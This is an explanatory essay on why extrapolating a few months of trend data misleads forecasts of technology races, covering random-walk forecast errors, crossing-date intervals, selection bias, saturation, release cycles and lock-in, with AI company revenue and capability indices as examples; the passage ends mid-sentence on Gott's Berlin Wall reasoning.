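# Predicting the outcome of a technology race from a few months of data

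## From a changing gap to a predicted winner

In a technology race, firms, countries or research groups compete to develop or sell a technology ahead of their rivals. Observers follow the race through measures like revenue, number of users, market share or scores on a standard test. When a competitor that was behind gains ground for several months, people often extend its recent rate of gain into the future to work out when it will draw level, which is called the crossing date. Forecasters call this method of fitting a trend to past values and continuing it beyond the last one extrapolation. Many people then assume that whoever leads after the crossing date will win in the long run.

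The race to build artificial intelligence has produced several such dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted growth trends to the revenues of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and found that the trends crossed in August 2026, but cautioned that this was not an all-things-considered forecast. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking company blog post, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag of open AI models, which anyone can download, behind closed ones. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after the post appeared. In mid-October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

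### An invented race

In a made-up example, two companies sell the same kind of software. The leader takes in 100 million dollars a month and the follower 50 million, so the ratio of their revenues is 2. The natural logarithm of that ratio, the log gap, is 0.69. It is zero when the revenues are equal and negative when the follower is ahead. Logarithms suit revenue because companies tend to grow by percentages. If the follower gains about 10% a month on the leader, the log gap shrinks by about 0.10 every month, whatever the size of the two businesses.

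Six months ago the log gap was 1.29, meaning the follower had just over a quarter of the leader's revenue. The gap has since closed by an average of 0.10 a month. The monthly changes varied randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the gap might close by 0.20 in one month and not at all in another. We want to predict who will lead in two years.

Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, gives the standard arithmetic for a series of this kind. A random walk is a series that takes a random step in each period, and its drift is the average step. The forecast for *k* periods ahead is the last value plus *k* times the drift, which here makes

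log gap after *k* months = 0.69 − 0.10 × *k*.

The forecast log gap reaches zero after 6.9 months. At 24 months it is −1.71, meaning the follower has five and a half times the leader's revenue. Six changes are a small basis for this forecast, which covers a period four times as long as the data.

A single-number forecast for a date two years away means little without a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. Random steps accumulate, so the interval for a random walk widens with the square root of the horizon. In Nau's example, the interval for a forecast four periods ahead is twice as wide as the interval for the next period. Intervals for crossing dates can be very wide. In 2004 Andrew Tatem and colleagues extrapolated the winning times in the Olympic 100 metres and found that the women's champion might first outrun the men's in 2156.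 Scientific American reported that their interval ran from 2064 to 2788.

### Three forms of a gap

The distance between two competitors can be a difference, a ratio or a time lag. The difference is the leader's value minus the follower's. The ratio is one divided by the other, and the log gap is another way of writing it. The time lag is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. Suppose that the leader's revenue doubles every year:

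| Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio | Log gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 5 months |

The difference has doubled while the ratio and the lag have shrunk. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that the follower is catching up or that it has fallen further behind.

The lag depends on the leader's path as well as on the two current values. If the leader had grown by only 10% a year on its way from 30 to 40, it would have passed 30 about three years ago, and the last entry in the table would be 36 months. The gap would then have narrowed as a ratio but widened in both other forms.

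The same thing happens in real data. *Trends in socioeconomic inequality in mortality during childhood between 1993 and 2021*, a study of India, compared the poorest and richest fifths of households. For deaths between the first month and the first birthday, the difference in rates fell from 26.5 to 9.7, but the ratio rose slightly, from 2.7 to 2.9. Health researchers have argued for years over which measure to trust in such cases. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on maternal and child health, treats the two as complementary, which seems right because they are useful for different purposes. The difference matters to a company that must match a rival's spending on factories, while the ratio matters to an investor comparing growth rates.

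Time lags are popular because they are easy to understand. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of 8 points on its capability index, or four months. But the leader keeps improving, so a four-month lag does not mean that the follower will catch up in four months. Similarly, the World Bank's *Measuring development in years* puts Finland at least 150 years ahead of the five least developed countries, meaning that they would need at least that long, at the typical historical pace, to reach where Finland is today.

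A lag can also grow while both competitors advance. Sicherl calculated in 1999 that Slovenia's lag behind Finland in internet hosts per inhabitant had grown from three years at the end of 1996 to nearly five by August 1999, after Slovenian growth slowed.

### Four premises

To get from six months of revenue to a long-run winner, a forecaster needs four things to be true:

1. The measure tracks what matters in the race.
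2. The estimate of the recent trend is accurate.
3. The trend will persist as far as the horizon.
4. Being ahead at some date settles the long-run outcome.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any score with an upper limit, an AI developer whose computing power grows exponentially will eventually catch up with one whose computing power grows exponentially faster, because both approach the limit. In chess, they point out, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. The phone has therefore caught up with the largest computer in the share of games won against people, but not necessarily in playing strength, which has no such limit.

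The gap between two competitors can shrink on one measure of an ability while growing on a related one. Suppose a task has many steps, each with a small chance of error. The longest task a competitor has an even chance of finishing without a mistake is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. A leader with an error rate of 0.5% manages about 138 steps, and a follower with 1% manages about 69. If both cut their error rates to a tenth, the gap between their success rates per step shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05. Their task lengths rise to about 1,386 and 693 steps, so the gap between those grows tenfold.

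Revenue is a more familiar measure, but it can also be misleading. A baker who sells through a café can record the full price that customers pay or only what is left after the café's cut, so two bakers with identical sales can report different revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes a similar difference in how the two AI companies account for some of their sales through cloud partners.

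Exchange rates show how hard it can be to estimate a trend. Nau took 2,669 daily values of the dollar–euro exchange rate, from January 1999 to August 2009. The rate rose overall, but the average daily rise was so small compared with the daily ups and downs that a standard statistical test could not distinguish it from zero, even with ten years of data. The invented race has a much stronger signal in each step, but only six steps. Nau also warns that this way of estimating drift is very sensitive to how much history the forecaster uses. The average change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of changes, so one odd month at the start of the series can alter the whole forecast.

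Sport has a well-known example of a trend that did not last. In 1992 the physiologists Brian Whipp and Susan Ward drew straight lines through the men's and women's running records and extended them. The marathon lines met in 1998, according to The Conversation's *Will women ever be able to compete against men in Olympic events*. Whipp told reporters that he would have thought the idea inconceivable without the data, and acknowledged that limited data might have made the marathon date wrong. Other researchers expected the women's improvement to slow, according to the Roanoke Times. The women's record was then 2 hours 21 minutes, and the men's was about 14 minutes faster. By 2019 the records were 2:14:04 and 2:01:39, according to the University of Waterloo. The men had reached the time at which the lines were supposed to meet, but the women's record was still more than 12 minutes slower than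 that.

Whether a lead settles the outcome is easiest to test in sports, where games have a definite end. *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (Clauset, Kogan and Redner, 2015) covers about 40,000 games in four sports. In the NBA, the score returned to a tie an average of 9.4 times per game, and only 6% of games were never tied again after the start. In one 2010 game, the Denver Nuggets led for 2,601 of the 2,880 seconds but won by only one point.

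In a simple random-walk model that fitted the basketball data well, a 10-point lead is 90% safe with just under eight minutes to play, while at half-time a team needs an 18-point lead to be equally safe. A lead's safety depends on its size relative to how much the score can still change in the time left. This comparison is harder to make for a technology race because it has no fixed end. A modest lead may be far from safe if the race goes on for another decade, or quite safe if early customers attract later ones.

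Someone who finds each of the four premises fairly plausible can still be overconfident about the conclusion. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. Even if a premise is false, the follower might still win for reasons unrelated to the trend.

### Which races people notice

Another difficulty arises before anyone fits a line, because people choose to forecast races in which something seems to be happening rather than choosing at random.

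If the log gap in each of a hundred races had no drift and moved at random, with the same monthly standard deviation as in the invented race (0.10), most of the gaps would change little over six months. But the fastest-closing gap would typically close by an average of about 0.10 a month through luck alone, as the gap in the invented race did. A reader who hears about only the fastest-closing race would not know about the other ninety-nine.

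Journalists do select in this way, at least when they cover elections. For *Transforming Stability into Change* (2019), Larsen and Fazekas collected all 487 regular voting-intention polls in Denmark between the 2011 election and the 2015 campaign, including those that no newspaper reported. In 82% of them, no party's support had changed by a statistically significant amount since the same firm's previous poll. Polls with larger changes still drew more coverage. A poll one standard deviation above the average amount of change drew about 9.4 articles, compared with 5.7 for a poll one standard deviation below. The pattern held even among polls with no significant change, so newsrooms were responding in part to noise. Of the articles, 58% mentioned change in the title and 86% did not mention uncertainty.

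Pacific Standard's *How Does the Media Choose Which Election Polls to Cover* describes a study of American television in 2008, in which polls with bigger shifts in the margin between Barack Obama and John McCain were more likely to get attention. Coverage of technology races could be skewed in a similar way, because a gap that is closing fast makes a better story than one that isn't changing. A company's accounts don't contain sampling error, as polls do, but its monthly revenue still varies partly by chance.

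Extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones, an effect called regression to the mean. A student with the top mark in one exam usually does a little worse in the next, because the top mark took some luck as well as ability, and the luck does not carry over. Similarly, a gap that has closed unusually fast probably reflects both luck and real drift, since races differ in their underlying drift. The best guess is therefore that the gap will keep closing in the coming months, but more slowly than it did when it drew attention.

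The six months of data alone cannot show how far below. A forecaster can also use a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the present one, such as followers that had half the leader's revenue and were gaining quickly. The share of those followers that led two years later is the base rate. It counts some of the races that were overlooked because they drew little attention, and a careful forecaster weighs it together with the recent trend.

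### Where the error lies

In the invented race, the latest log gap and its recent drift are very good evidence about next month's gap, and a forecaster who ignored them would do worse. The fallacy is to treat a poorly estimated and possibly temporary rate as settled over a long horizon.

An error in the drift matters more over longer horizons because the forecast multiplies the drift by the number of months. Suppose the gap is actually closing by 0.05 a month instead of the estimated 0.10. Next month's forecast is then off by 0.05, half an ordinary monthly movement. The forecast for two years ahead is off by 1.2, almost twice today's gap.

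Even so, the follower would be ahead by then. The leader stays ahead after 24 months only if the gap closes by less than 0.029 a month on average, so the follower would still be in front if the trend slowed by two-thirds. It isn't a fallacy to infer from these six months that the follower has a good chance of being ahead in two years, but it is one to declare that the follower will pass the leader in seven months, be more than five times as large in two years and stay in front for good.

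## What six months of data can say about a trend

At long horizons, the accuracy of the forecast for the invented race depends mostly on how well six monthly changes can measure the drift. In the random-walk model, each month's change in the log gap is the drift plus noise:

change = μ + noise

μ (mu) is the true drift, which we can't observe. The noise averages zero, has a standard deviation of *K*, and is unrelated from one month to the next. Its effects are permanent. Stock and Watson explain in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* (1988) that each random change becomes the new base for later growth. For example, a company that unexpectedly wins a large customer keeps that customer's revenue and grows from there.

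### Where the forecast error comes from

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applies this model to technology costs, derives a formula for its forecast errors, and tests the formula on 53 technologies. Suppose a forecaster has seen *m* monthly changes and wants to predict the log gap τ (tau) months ahead.

1. The future log gap will be today's value, plus τ times the true drift, plus τ new pieces of noise.
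2. The forecast is today's value plus τ times the estimated drift, which is the average of the *m* observed changes.
3. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves τ × (true drift − estimated drift), plus the τ new pieces of noise.
4. The variances of unrelated random quantities add up, so the new noise has a variance of τ*K*².
5. The average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the error in the drift contributes τ²*K*²/*m*.
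6. The estimated drift contains only past noise, which is unrelated to future noise, so these two variances also add up:

forecast-error variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Future noise and drift error contribute equally when the forecast horizon is as long as the data (τ = *m*). At longer horizons, drift error contributes more. Nau's square-root rule for random walks covers only the future noise.

Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that the forecast variance grows with the square of the horizon when the forecaster has to estimate the drift. He found the same for series that scatter around a fixed straight line, so switching to that model doesn't avoid the problem.

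The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, so Farmer and Lafond use Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution when data are scarce. With six changes, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. The estimate of *K* from six changes is also imprecise. If their standard deviation is 0.10, the 95% interval for *K* runs from about 0.06 to 0.25.

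### The invented race, with its errors

In the invented race, *K* is 0.10 and *m* is 6, so the standard error of the drift is 0.10/√6, or about 0.041 a month. The gap appears to be closing by 0.10 a month, but the 95% interval runs from closing by 0.205 to widening by 0.005. The interval just includes zero, so six months of data are not quite enough to show, at that level, that the gap is closing at all.

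The table applies the formula at four horizons. The last two columns give the follower's revenue as a multiple of the leader's.

| Horizon | Variance from future noise | Variance from drift error | Central forecast | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.55 | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| 6 months | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.91 | 0.45 to 1.8 |
| 12 months | 0.120 | 0.240 | 1.7 | 0.50 to 5.6 |
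| 24 months | 0.240 | 0.960 | 5.5 | 0.6 to 50 |

The forecast for next month is useful, but the two-year forecast for the follower's revenue ranges from about 0.6 to 50 times the leader's. Error in the estimated drift accounts for 80% of the variance in that two-year forecast. If the same drift and noise estimates came from 60 months of data, the range would narrow to about 2 to 15 times. Knowing the drift exactly would narrow it only a little more, to about 2.5 to 12 times.

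Many published intervals are of that last, narrow kind. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) lists four sources of uncertainty: random errors, estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue. Intervals for time series generally account only for the random errors. The formula here also accounts for uncertainty in the estimated drift, but not for the choice of model or whether the process will continue.

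One technology can still be the likely winner when the interval is wide. Farmer and Lafond show how to turn this kind of forecast into a probability that one technology will overtake another, and the same approach gives the follower about a 91% chance of leading after 24 months. That figure assumes that the drift is constant and that nobody picked this race because its gap was closing fast.

### When one month's change spills into the next

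Suppose a large customer signs up halfway through March. The company records half a month's revenue from that customer in March and a full month's in April, so one signup raises revenue two months in a row. Monthly changes linked in this way can look like a trend, and six of them contain less information than six unrelated ones.

Farmer and Lafond found signs of such correlation in technology costs, and suggest that yearly averaging may be part of the reason. Their corrected model adds a fraction θ (theta) of the previous period's shock to each change. The forecast stays the same, but its error variance becomes

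*K*²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m* + θ²)(τ + τ²/*m*) − 2θ]

which reduces to the simpler formula when θ is zero. Their series were too short to estimate θ separately for each technology, so they used one value for all of them. A value of 0.63, which makes the correlation between neighbouring changes about 0.45, best matched the size of the actual forecast errors. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only 0.25.

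Setting θ to 0.63 raises the 24-month variance in the invented race from 1.2 to about 2.1 and widens the 90% interval to between 0.3 and 100 times the leader's revenue. These figures are only rough. Farmer and Lafond warn that the approximation is poor for very short series, and a θ fitted to yearly technology costs may not suit monthly revenue.

### Why the crossing date can be "never"

The time until the crossing is today's log gap divided by the monthly closing rate, or 0.69/0.10 = 6.9 months. The closing rate is uncertain, and dividing by it makes the range of possible times lopsided. If the gap closes by 0.15 a month, the crossing comes 2.3 months sooner, but if it closes by 0.05, the crossing comes 6.9 months later. At 0.01 the crossing is almost six years away, and at zero there is no crossing.

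Applying this division to the 95% interval for the drift gives crossing dates from about three months away to never. The 90% interval runs from just under four months to 39 months. The 50% interval, from about five to ten months, is much more informative.

Fieller's theorem gives confidence limits for the ratio of two estimated quantities. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains it with a plot that has the closing rate on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis. The slope of the line from the origin to the estimated point is the crossing date. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty, and the slopes of the lines from the origin that touch or cross it give the confidence limits. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, one of those lines is vertical and its slope is infinite. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) proves that this construction gives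 the same limits as Fieller's algebra.

The limits take one of three forms. If the closing rate clearly differs from zero, they enclose an ordinary interval. If it doesn't, they may exclude only a middle range of values, or exclude nothing. *On Some Problems of Confidence Region Construction* (2021) works through the simplest case of an excluded middle range, in which an interval for a mean includes zero and the interval for its reciprocal therefore splits into two unbounded pieces. The invented race's 95% interval also splits in two, containing every date more than 3.4 months in the future and every date more than about 140 months in the past. It includes past dates because the gap may be widening, in which case the trend line crosses zero in the past.

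A common shortcut assumes the ratio's error is symmetrical. For the invented race, it gives a finite interval, from −0.3 to 14 months. But Franz cites a theorem that if a method can never produce an infinite interval, its actual confidence level can be arbitrarily far below the stated one. Reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite has the same flaw, so a forecaster who publishes a crossing date only when the trend is statistically significant may be much less reliable than the stated 95%.

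These ranges are for the date when the trend line crosses zero. Future noise will also affect the actual gap. Even if we knew the drift was exactly 0.10 a month, the month when the gap first closed would have a standard deviation of about two and a half months.

### Two noisy companies, one gap

The noise in the gap comes from both companies. Since the log gap is the leader's log revenue minus the follower's, its variance is

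*K*² = (leader's variance) + (follower's variance) − 2 × (covariance)

where the covariance measures how far the two companies' random changes move together. If each company's monthly growth has a standard deviation of 0.07 and the two are unrelated, *K* is about 0.10. The gap is then noisier than either company.

A shock that affects both companies, such as a recession or a holiday season, may change their revenues by similar percentages and leave the ratio almost the same. If their growth rates have a correlation of 0.5, *K* falls to 0.07, and the 95% range for the crossing date narrows from between 3 months and never to about 4 to 26 months. Direct competition can have the opposite effect, because a customer who switches lowers one company's revenue and raises the other's. With a correlation of −0.5, *K* rises to about 0.12.

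A forecaster should therefore measure *K* from the history of the gap itself. Forecasting each company separately and then checking whether the two intervals overlap ignores the covariance between the companies.

Farmer and Lafond compare solar panels, whose cost was falling by about 10% a year, with a hypothetical rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and wasn't improving on average. They assume that random changes in the two costs are unrelated. Solar's expected cost fell below the rival's after about 11 years, however much the rival's cost fluctuated. The size of those fluctuations affected only how sure anyone could be that solar would be cheaper by a given year.

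### A good fit to the past

A straight line through the seven monthly values of the invented race would typically have an R² of about 0.9, meaning that it accounts for about 90% of the variance in those values. People often judge a trend by its R², and this line would look convincing on a chart, but the good fit would not make the two-year forecast any less uncertain.

Nelson and Kang (1983) showed in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that regressing a random walk with no drift on time produces an R² of around 0.44, regardless of sample length. Conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend in such a series. Each value in a random walk is the previous value plus a random step, so neighbouring values are similar and the series usually ends some distance from where it began. A straight line can fit much of that movement after the fact, even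 though the next step is as likely to go up as down.

Relating one competitor's series to another's can be just as misleading. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a classic demonstration by Granger and Newbold in which one random walk appears to explain another, independent one with a high R². The estimated relationship doesn't reliably shrink to zero as more data arrive.

Trend forecasts can fail even with far more than six data points. Stock and Watson fitted one straight line to the logarithm of US output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, using about nine and ten years of quarterly data. Extended to 1987, the two lines gave forecasts that weren't close to each other or to actual output. The error bands were also unreliable, because they relied on the assumption that output would keep returning to a fixed line. More generally, prediction intervals tend to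 be too narrow because forecasts are often less accurate than the fit to past data would suggest (Chatfield, *Prediction Intervals*, 1998).

### Why weekly data barely help

The average change over six months depends only on the first and last values. This would still be true if the companies provided weekly figures, which would give 26 changes instead of the few available from six data points.

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, shows that the accuracy of an estimated average stock return depends on the total time observed, not on the number of readings. *Local increment inference for time-inhomogeneous drift in Gaussian processes* (2026) similarly shows that, for a different class of random process, the error in a constant drift depends only on the noise at the two ends of the record, however closely spaced the readings are. In the invented race, the standard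 error of the drift is 0.041 a month with either weekly or monthly data. We would need 100 months of data to reduce it to 0.01.

Weekly data improve the estimate of *K*. Merton calculates that a variance estimated from daily returns is about nineteen times as precise as one estimated from annual returns over the same years. With 26 weekly changes, the forecaster can make a smaller allowance for uncertainty in *K*, and the 95% range for the crossing date narrows from "three months to never" to about 4 to 44 months. This improvement requires the weekly changes to be unrelated to one another, and billing cycles and paydays would probably make them related.

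More readings also help when each one is an inaccurate measurement of an underlying level. *Researcher bias and the enduring gap* criticises the forecast that women will overtake men in the 100 metres for relying only on Olympic finals, which last about ten seconds and are held once every four years. Results from many competitions would show how fast the best sprinters could run in a given year better than a single final does. Unlike the noise in a random walk, these measurement errors don't carry over into later readings.

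### Series that look too smooth to doubt

Under this model, six points measure the drift well if the series hardly fluctuates. If *K* in the invented race were 0.01 instead of 0.10, the 95% range for the crossing date would be 6.3 to 7.7 months, and the 90% interval for the follower's size after two years would be 4.4 to 6.9 times the leader's.

Fast but smooth trends seem to be uncommon in technology costs. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster tended to have larger noise. On their fitted line, a technology that improves by 0.10 a year has a *K* of about 0.10, the same ratio of drift to noise as in the invented race. Transistors were much steadier relative to their drift, with costs falling by 0.50 a year and a *K* of 0.24. With six years of such data, the 95% interval for the drift would still run from about 0.25 to 0.75.

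A series can also look smooth because of how people report it. If the companies in the invented race published three-month averages, the changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 instead of 0.10, although the underlying businesses would be no steadier. Cumulative totals, such as the number of units a company has ever sold, are smoother still. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that cumulative production is a smoothed version of production and can be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth. A forecaster who estimates *K* from a smoothed series will make the interval too narrow.

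When *K* is truly small, the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption that the drift stays constant. Suppose the closing rate fell by a third, from 0.10 to 0.067 a month, just after the six months ended. Two years later, the follower would have about 2.5 times the leader's revenue, far below the interval of 4.4 to 6.9. The six data points would be the same with or without this later slowdown.

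## Why gaps change speed: saturation, responses and lock-in

When a gap starts to close more slowly, there is usually a cause, such as a nearly full market or a price cut by the leader, and a forecaster can sometimes see the slowdown coming. In a race that moves by product launches, the gap may only have seemed to close because of the timing of the last launch. Where customers attract more customers, the size of an early lead can matter much more than how fast it is changing.

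### Growth towards a ceiling

Sales of a new product slow down once most of the people who want it have it, and a test score can't go above 100%. The usual model of this slowing, or saturation, is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that people also call a sigmoid:

value after *t* periods = *C* / (1 + (*C*/*x* − 1) × e^(−*rt*))

Here *x* is the starting value, *C* is the ceiling, and *r* is the growth rate when the value is tiny. The quantity grows at a rate of *r* × (1 − value/*C*), so its growth rate is 99% of *r* at 1% of the ceiling and half of *r* at half the ceiling. The curve is steepest at that halfway point, called the inflection point, and flattens after it.

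The table follows two logistic curves that start at 1 and would double every period if they had no ceiling.

| Periods | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 100 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16 |
| 6 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 64 |
| 10 | 19.6 | 91.2 | 1,024 |

After two periods the logarithms of the two curves differ by only 0.11, about the size of one ordinary monthly movement in the invented race, yet the curves end up differing by a factor of five. A ceiling fitted to the first few points will therefore mostly reflect noise. Better information about the ceiling has to come from outside the series, such as the number of households that could buy the product.

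Saturation can also narrow a gap without ever producing a crossing. Suppose the follower traces the leader's path two periods later, and both have a ceiling of 100. When the leader is at 39 and the follower at 14, the log gap is 1.04. Two periods later they are at 72 and 39, and the log gap is 0.61. A straight line through those two gaps reaches zero in just under three more periods, but the actual gap is 0.23 after two more periods and 0.07 after four. It never reaches zero, because the follower stays two periods behind.

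When a test has a known ceiling, a forecaster can at least allow for gains shrinking as scores approach it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with a practical ceiling near 93%, on which successive AI models scored 43.9%, 86.4%, 88.7% and 90.2%. The last two gains each removed about 35% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, although at 2.3 and 1.5 points they look like stagnation.

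### How rivals respond

Extending a trend line means assuming that the leader will carry on as before, but the leader can see the data too and may respond. In the invented race, it might cut its prices by 20% to keep its customers. Its revenue would immediately drop by a fifth, shrinking the log gap by 0.22, more than the old trend would in two months. If the lower prices then halved the follower's rate of gain, the follower would overtake it after 9.4 months instead of 6.9.

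An observer who updated the trend one month after the price cut would reach the opposite conclusion. The gap would have just closed by 0.27, its largest monthly change on the central path, and the average over seven months would put the crossing 3.4 months away, when it would actually be 8.4 months away. Counting customers instead of revenue would avoid this error, because the price cut would not reduce the number of customers.

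The leader may also decide not to respond. A 20% price cut would initially cost it 20 million dollars a month, but would cost the follower only 10 million. Large companies therefore have a reason to wait, and a forecaster can't assume a response will come in time to matter.

Imitation also takes time. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. If the follower is gaining because of a new idea, six months of data may end before the leader can copy it. Moving engineers and money into the contested product may take even longer to affect sales.

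Governments can change a race too. According to the market research firm Canalys, the Chinese company Huawei passed Samsung in the second quarter of 2020 to become the world's largest seller of smartphones. American export rules then cut off its supply of advanced chips, and by the last quarter of the year it had dropped out of the top five. A forecaster who extrapolated Huawei's growth could have correctly predicted that it would pass Samsung but been badly wrong about which company would be ahead six months later.

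These responses mostly slow whoever is gaining, which is one reason to use a damped trend, a forecast in which the recent trend fades further into the future. They can also speed a trend up, for example when investors see a company gaining and give it more money.

### Release dates

Some gaps change in jumps. The gap between two AI companies' best public models, for example, changes mainly when one of them releases a better model. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, can be used to track the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's over six months.

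| Date | New models | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 150.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | 156.2 | 155.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 155.0 | 3.6 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 158.6 | 155.9 | 2.6 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 155.9 | 5.8 |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 161.7 | 157.7 | 4.0 |
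| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.7 | 162.5 | −0.8 |

Extending the trend from December to early February puts Anthropic level with OpenAI around 23 February, but OpenAI's lead nearly tripled in March. Extending the trend from early February to 23 April has OpenAI's lead growing by 1.8 points a month, but Anthropic moved ahead 47 days later. Many of the scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so it is unclear which company was ahead in February and June.

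Two equally good companies can produce the same kind of pattern. Suppose each releases a model every six months that is seven points better than its last, and their releases are three months apart. The gap between them will switch between +3.5 and −3.5 points every three months. Anyone who starts measuring just after one company's release and stops just after the other's will find a seven-point swing, although neither company is gaining on the other in the long run.

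Comparing leads at the same point in the release cycle helps. OpenAI's lead was 5.1 points just after its December release and 5.8 points just after its April release, so it had hardly changed. This comparison is less reliable when companies time their releases in response to each other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the index on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. That is too little time to develop a new model from scratch, but perhaps enough to bring a release forward.

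A company's lead over a whole field tends to jump when it releases something and then shrink, because some rival is nearly always releasing something too. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A company that releases nothing for six months can therefore expect to lose about seven points relative to the top score, then regain some or all of them in a day with its next release.

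### When an early lead sustains itself

The mechanisms above mostly make a recent trend less reliable, but lock-in can make an early lead permanent. The standard account is the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

His model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of user in equal numbers, who arrive one at a time in random order. One kind prefers A and the other prefers B, but both value a technology more the more adopters it already has. Users therefore pick their favourite unless the other technology leads by enough adopters to outweigh that preference.

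Suppose that the preference is worth slightly less than ten adopters. A's lead will go up or down by one at random until one of the technologies is ten ahead. From then on, both kinds of user choose that technology, and its rival gets no new users. In this example, A's chance of winning and the average wait for an outcome are

chance that A wins = (10 + A's lead) / 20

average number of further adopters before lock-in = 100 − (A's lead)²

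From a level start, each technology has an even chance of winning, and lock-in takes 100 adopters on average. If A leads by five, its chance is 75% and lock-in takes another 75 adopters on average. These figures are the same whether A built its lead last week or over several years. If adopters added no value for later users, the lead would still wander at random, but there would be no lock-in and the market shares would tend towards a half each.

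Arthur also used an example in which the market settles on the worse technology. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 3 for every ten. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and each later user picks A for the same reason. After 100 adopters A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with the same number.

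The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that people who can foresee this have a reason to prevent it. If a company owns B, it can pay early users to adopt it and recover the money later. In Arthur's example, the payments would total only about 63, because B overtakes an unused A after 20 adopters. By the hundredth adopter, each user would be 14 better off than with A, and the owner could charge for part of that gain.

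The best-known real example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it because it came first, although the rival Dvorak layout was faster. Liebowitz and Margolis questioned this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), tracing much of the evidence for Dvorak to a wartime US Navy study in which August Dvorak was probably involved. A government test in 1956 found no good case for retraining typists on Dvorak.

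Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early events can affect which technology wins, but they doubt that markets often get stuck with a product that people know to be worse and could profitably replace. If they are right, a lead in users is less safe than Arthur's model suggests when the follower's product is clearly better. Their argument matters less when the two products are about equally good, because either could then win without leaving people stuck with a worse one.

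### What an urn can say about early luck

The Pólya urn shows how much an early lead should count. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. On each turn, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. A colour that gets ahead is more likely to be drawn next, much as a popular product attracts more buyers.

If five of the first six draws are red, the urn holds six red balls and two black ones. Red then has a 94% chance of ending up with the majority, but its final share after a very large number of draws is still uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 0.48 to 0.95. If 50 of the first 60 draws are red, the interval narrows to about 0.74 to 0.90. By then, one more draw changes little, whereas the first draw gave its colour a 75% chance of a final majority.

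Red's share rose from 50% to 75% over the first six draws. Its expected final share is still 75%, so a trend line that continued upwards would overestimate it. An early lead in the urn tends to last, but the rise that produced it doesn't help predict further change. Most customers for a young technology have yet to choose, so a large market share may be more like five red draws out of six than 50 out of 60, and could still change a lot.

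The urn's draws also follow exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random, with every possible bias equally likely. In a market that worked like this, nobody could tell from sales records whether the winner got ahead by luck or was the more attractive product from the start. Settling the dispute between Arthur and his critics therefore takes evidence about the products themselves.

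In versions of the urn with stronger reinforcement, the probability of drawing the leading colour is higher than its share of the balls. One colour then ends up with nearly all the balls, as in Arthur's model, and an early lead matters more.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

A defender of extrapolation can accept all of this and point out that trends often continue for years after people expect them to end. If we have no idea what is causing a trend, we also have no reason to think it will end now.

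The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this into a rule in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993). He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned as follows:

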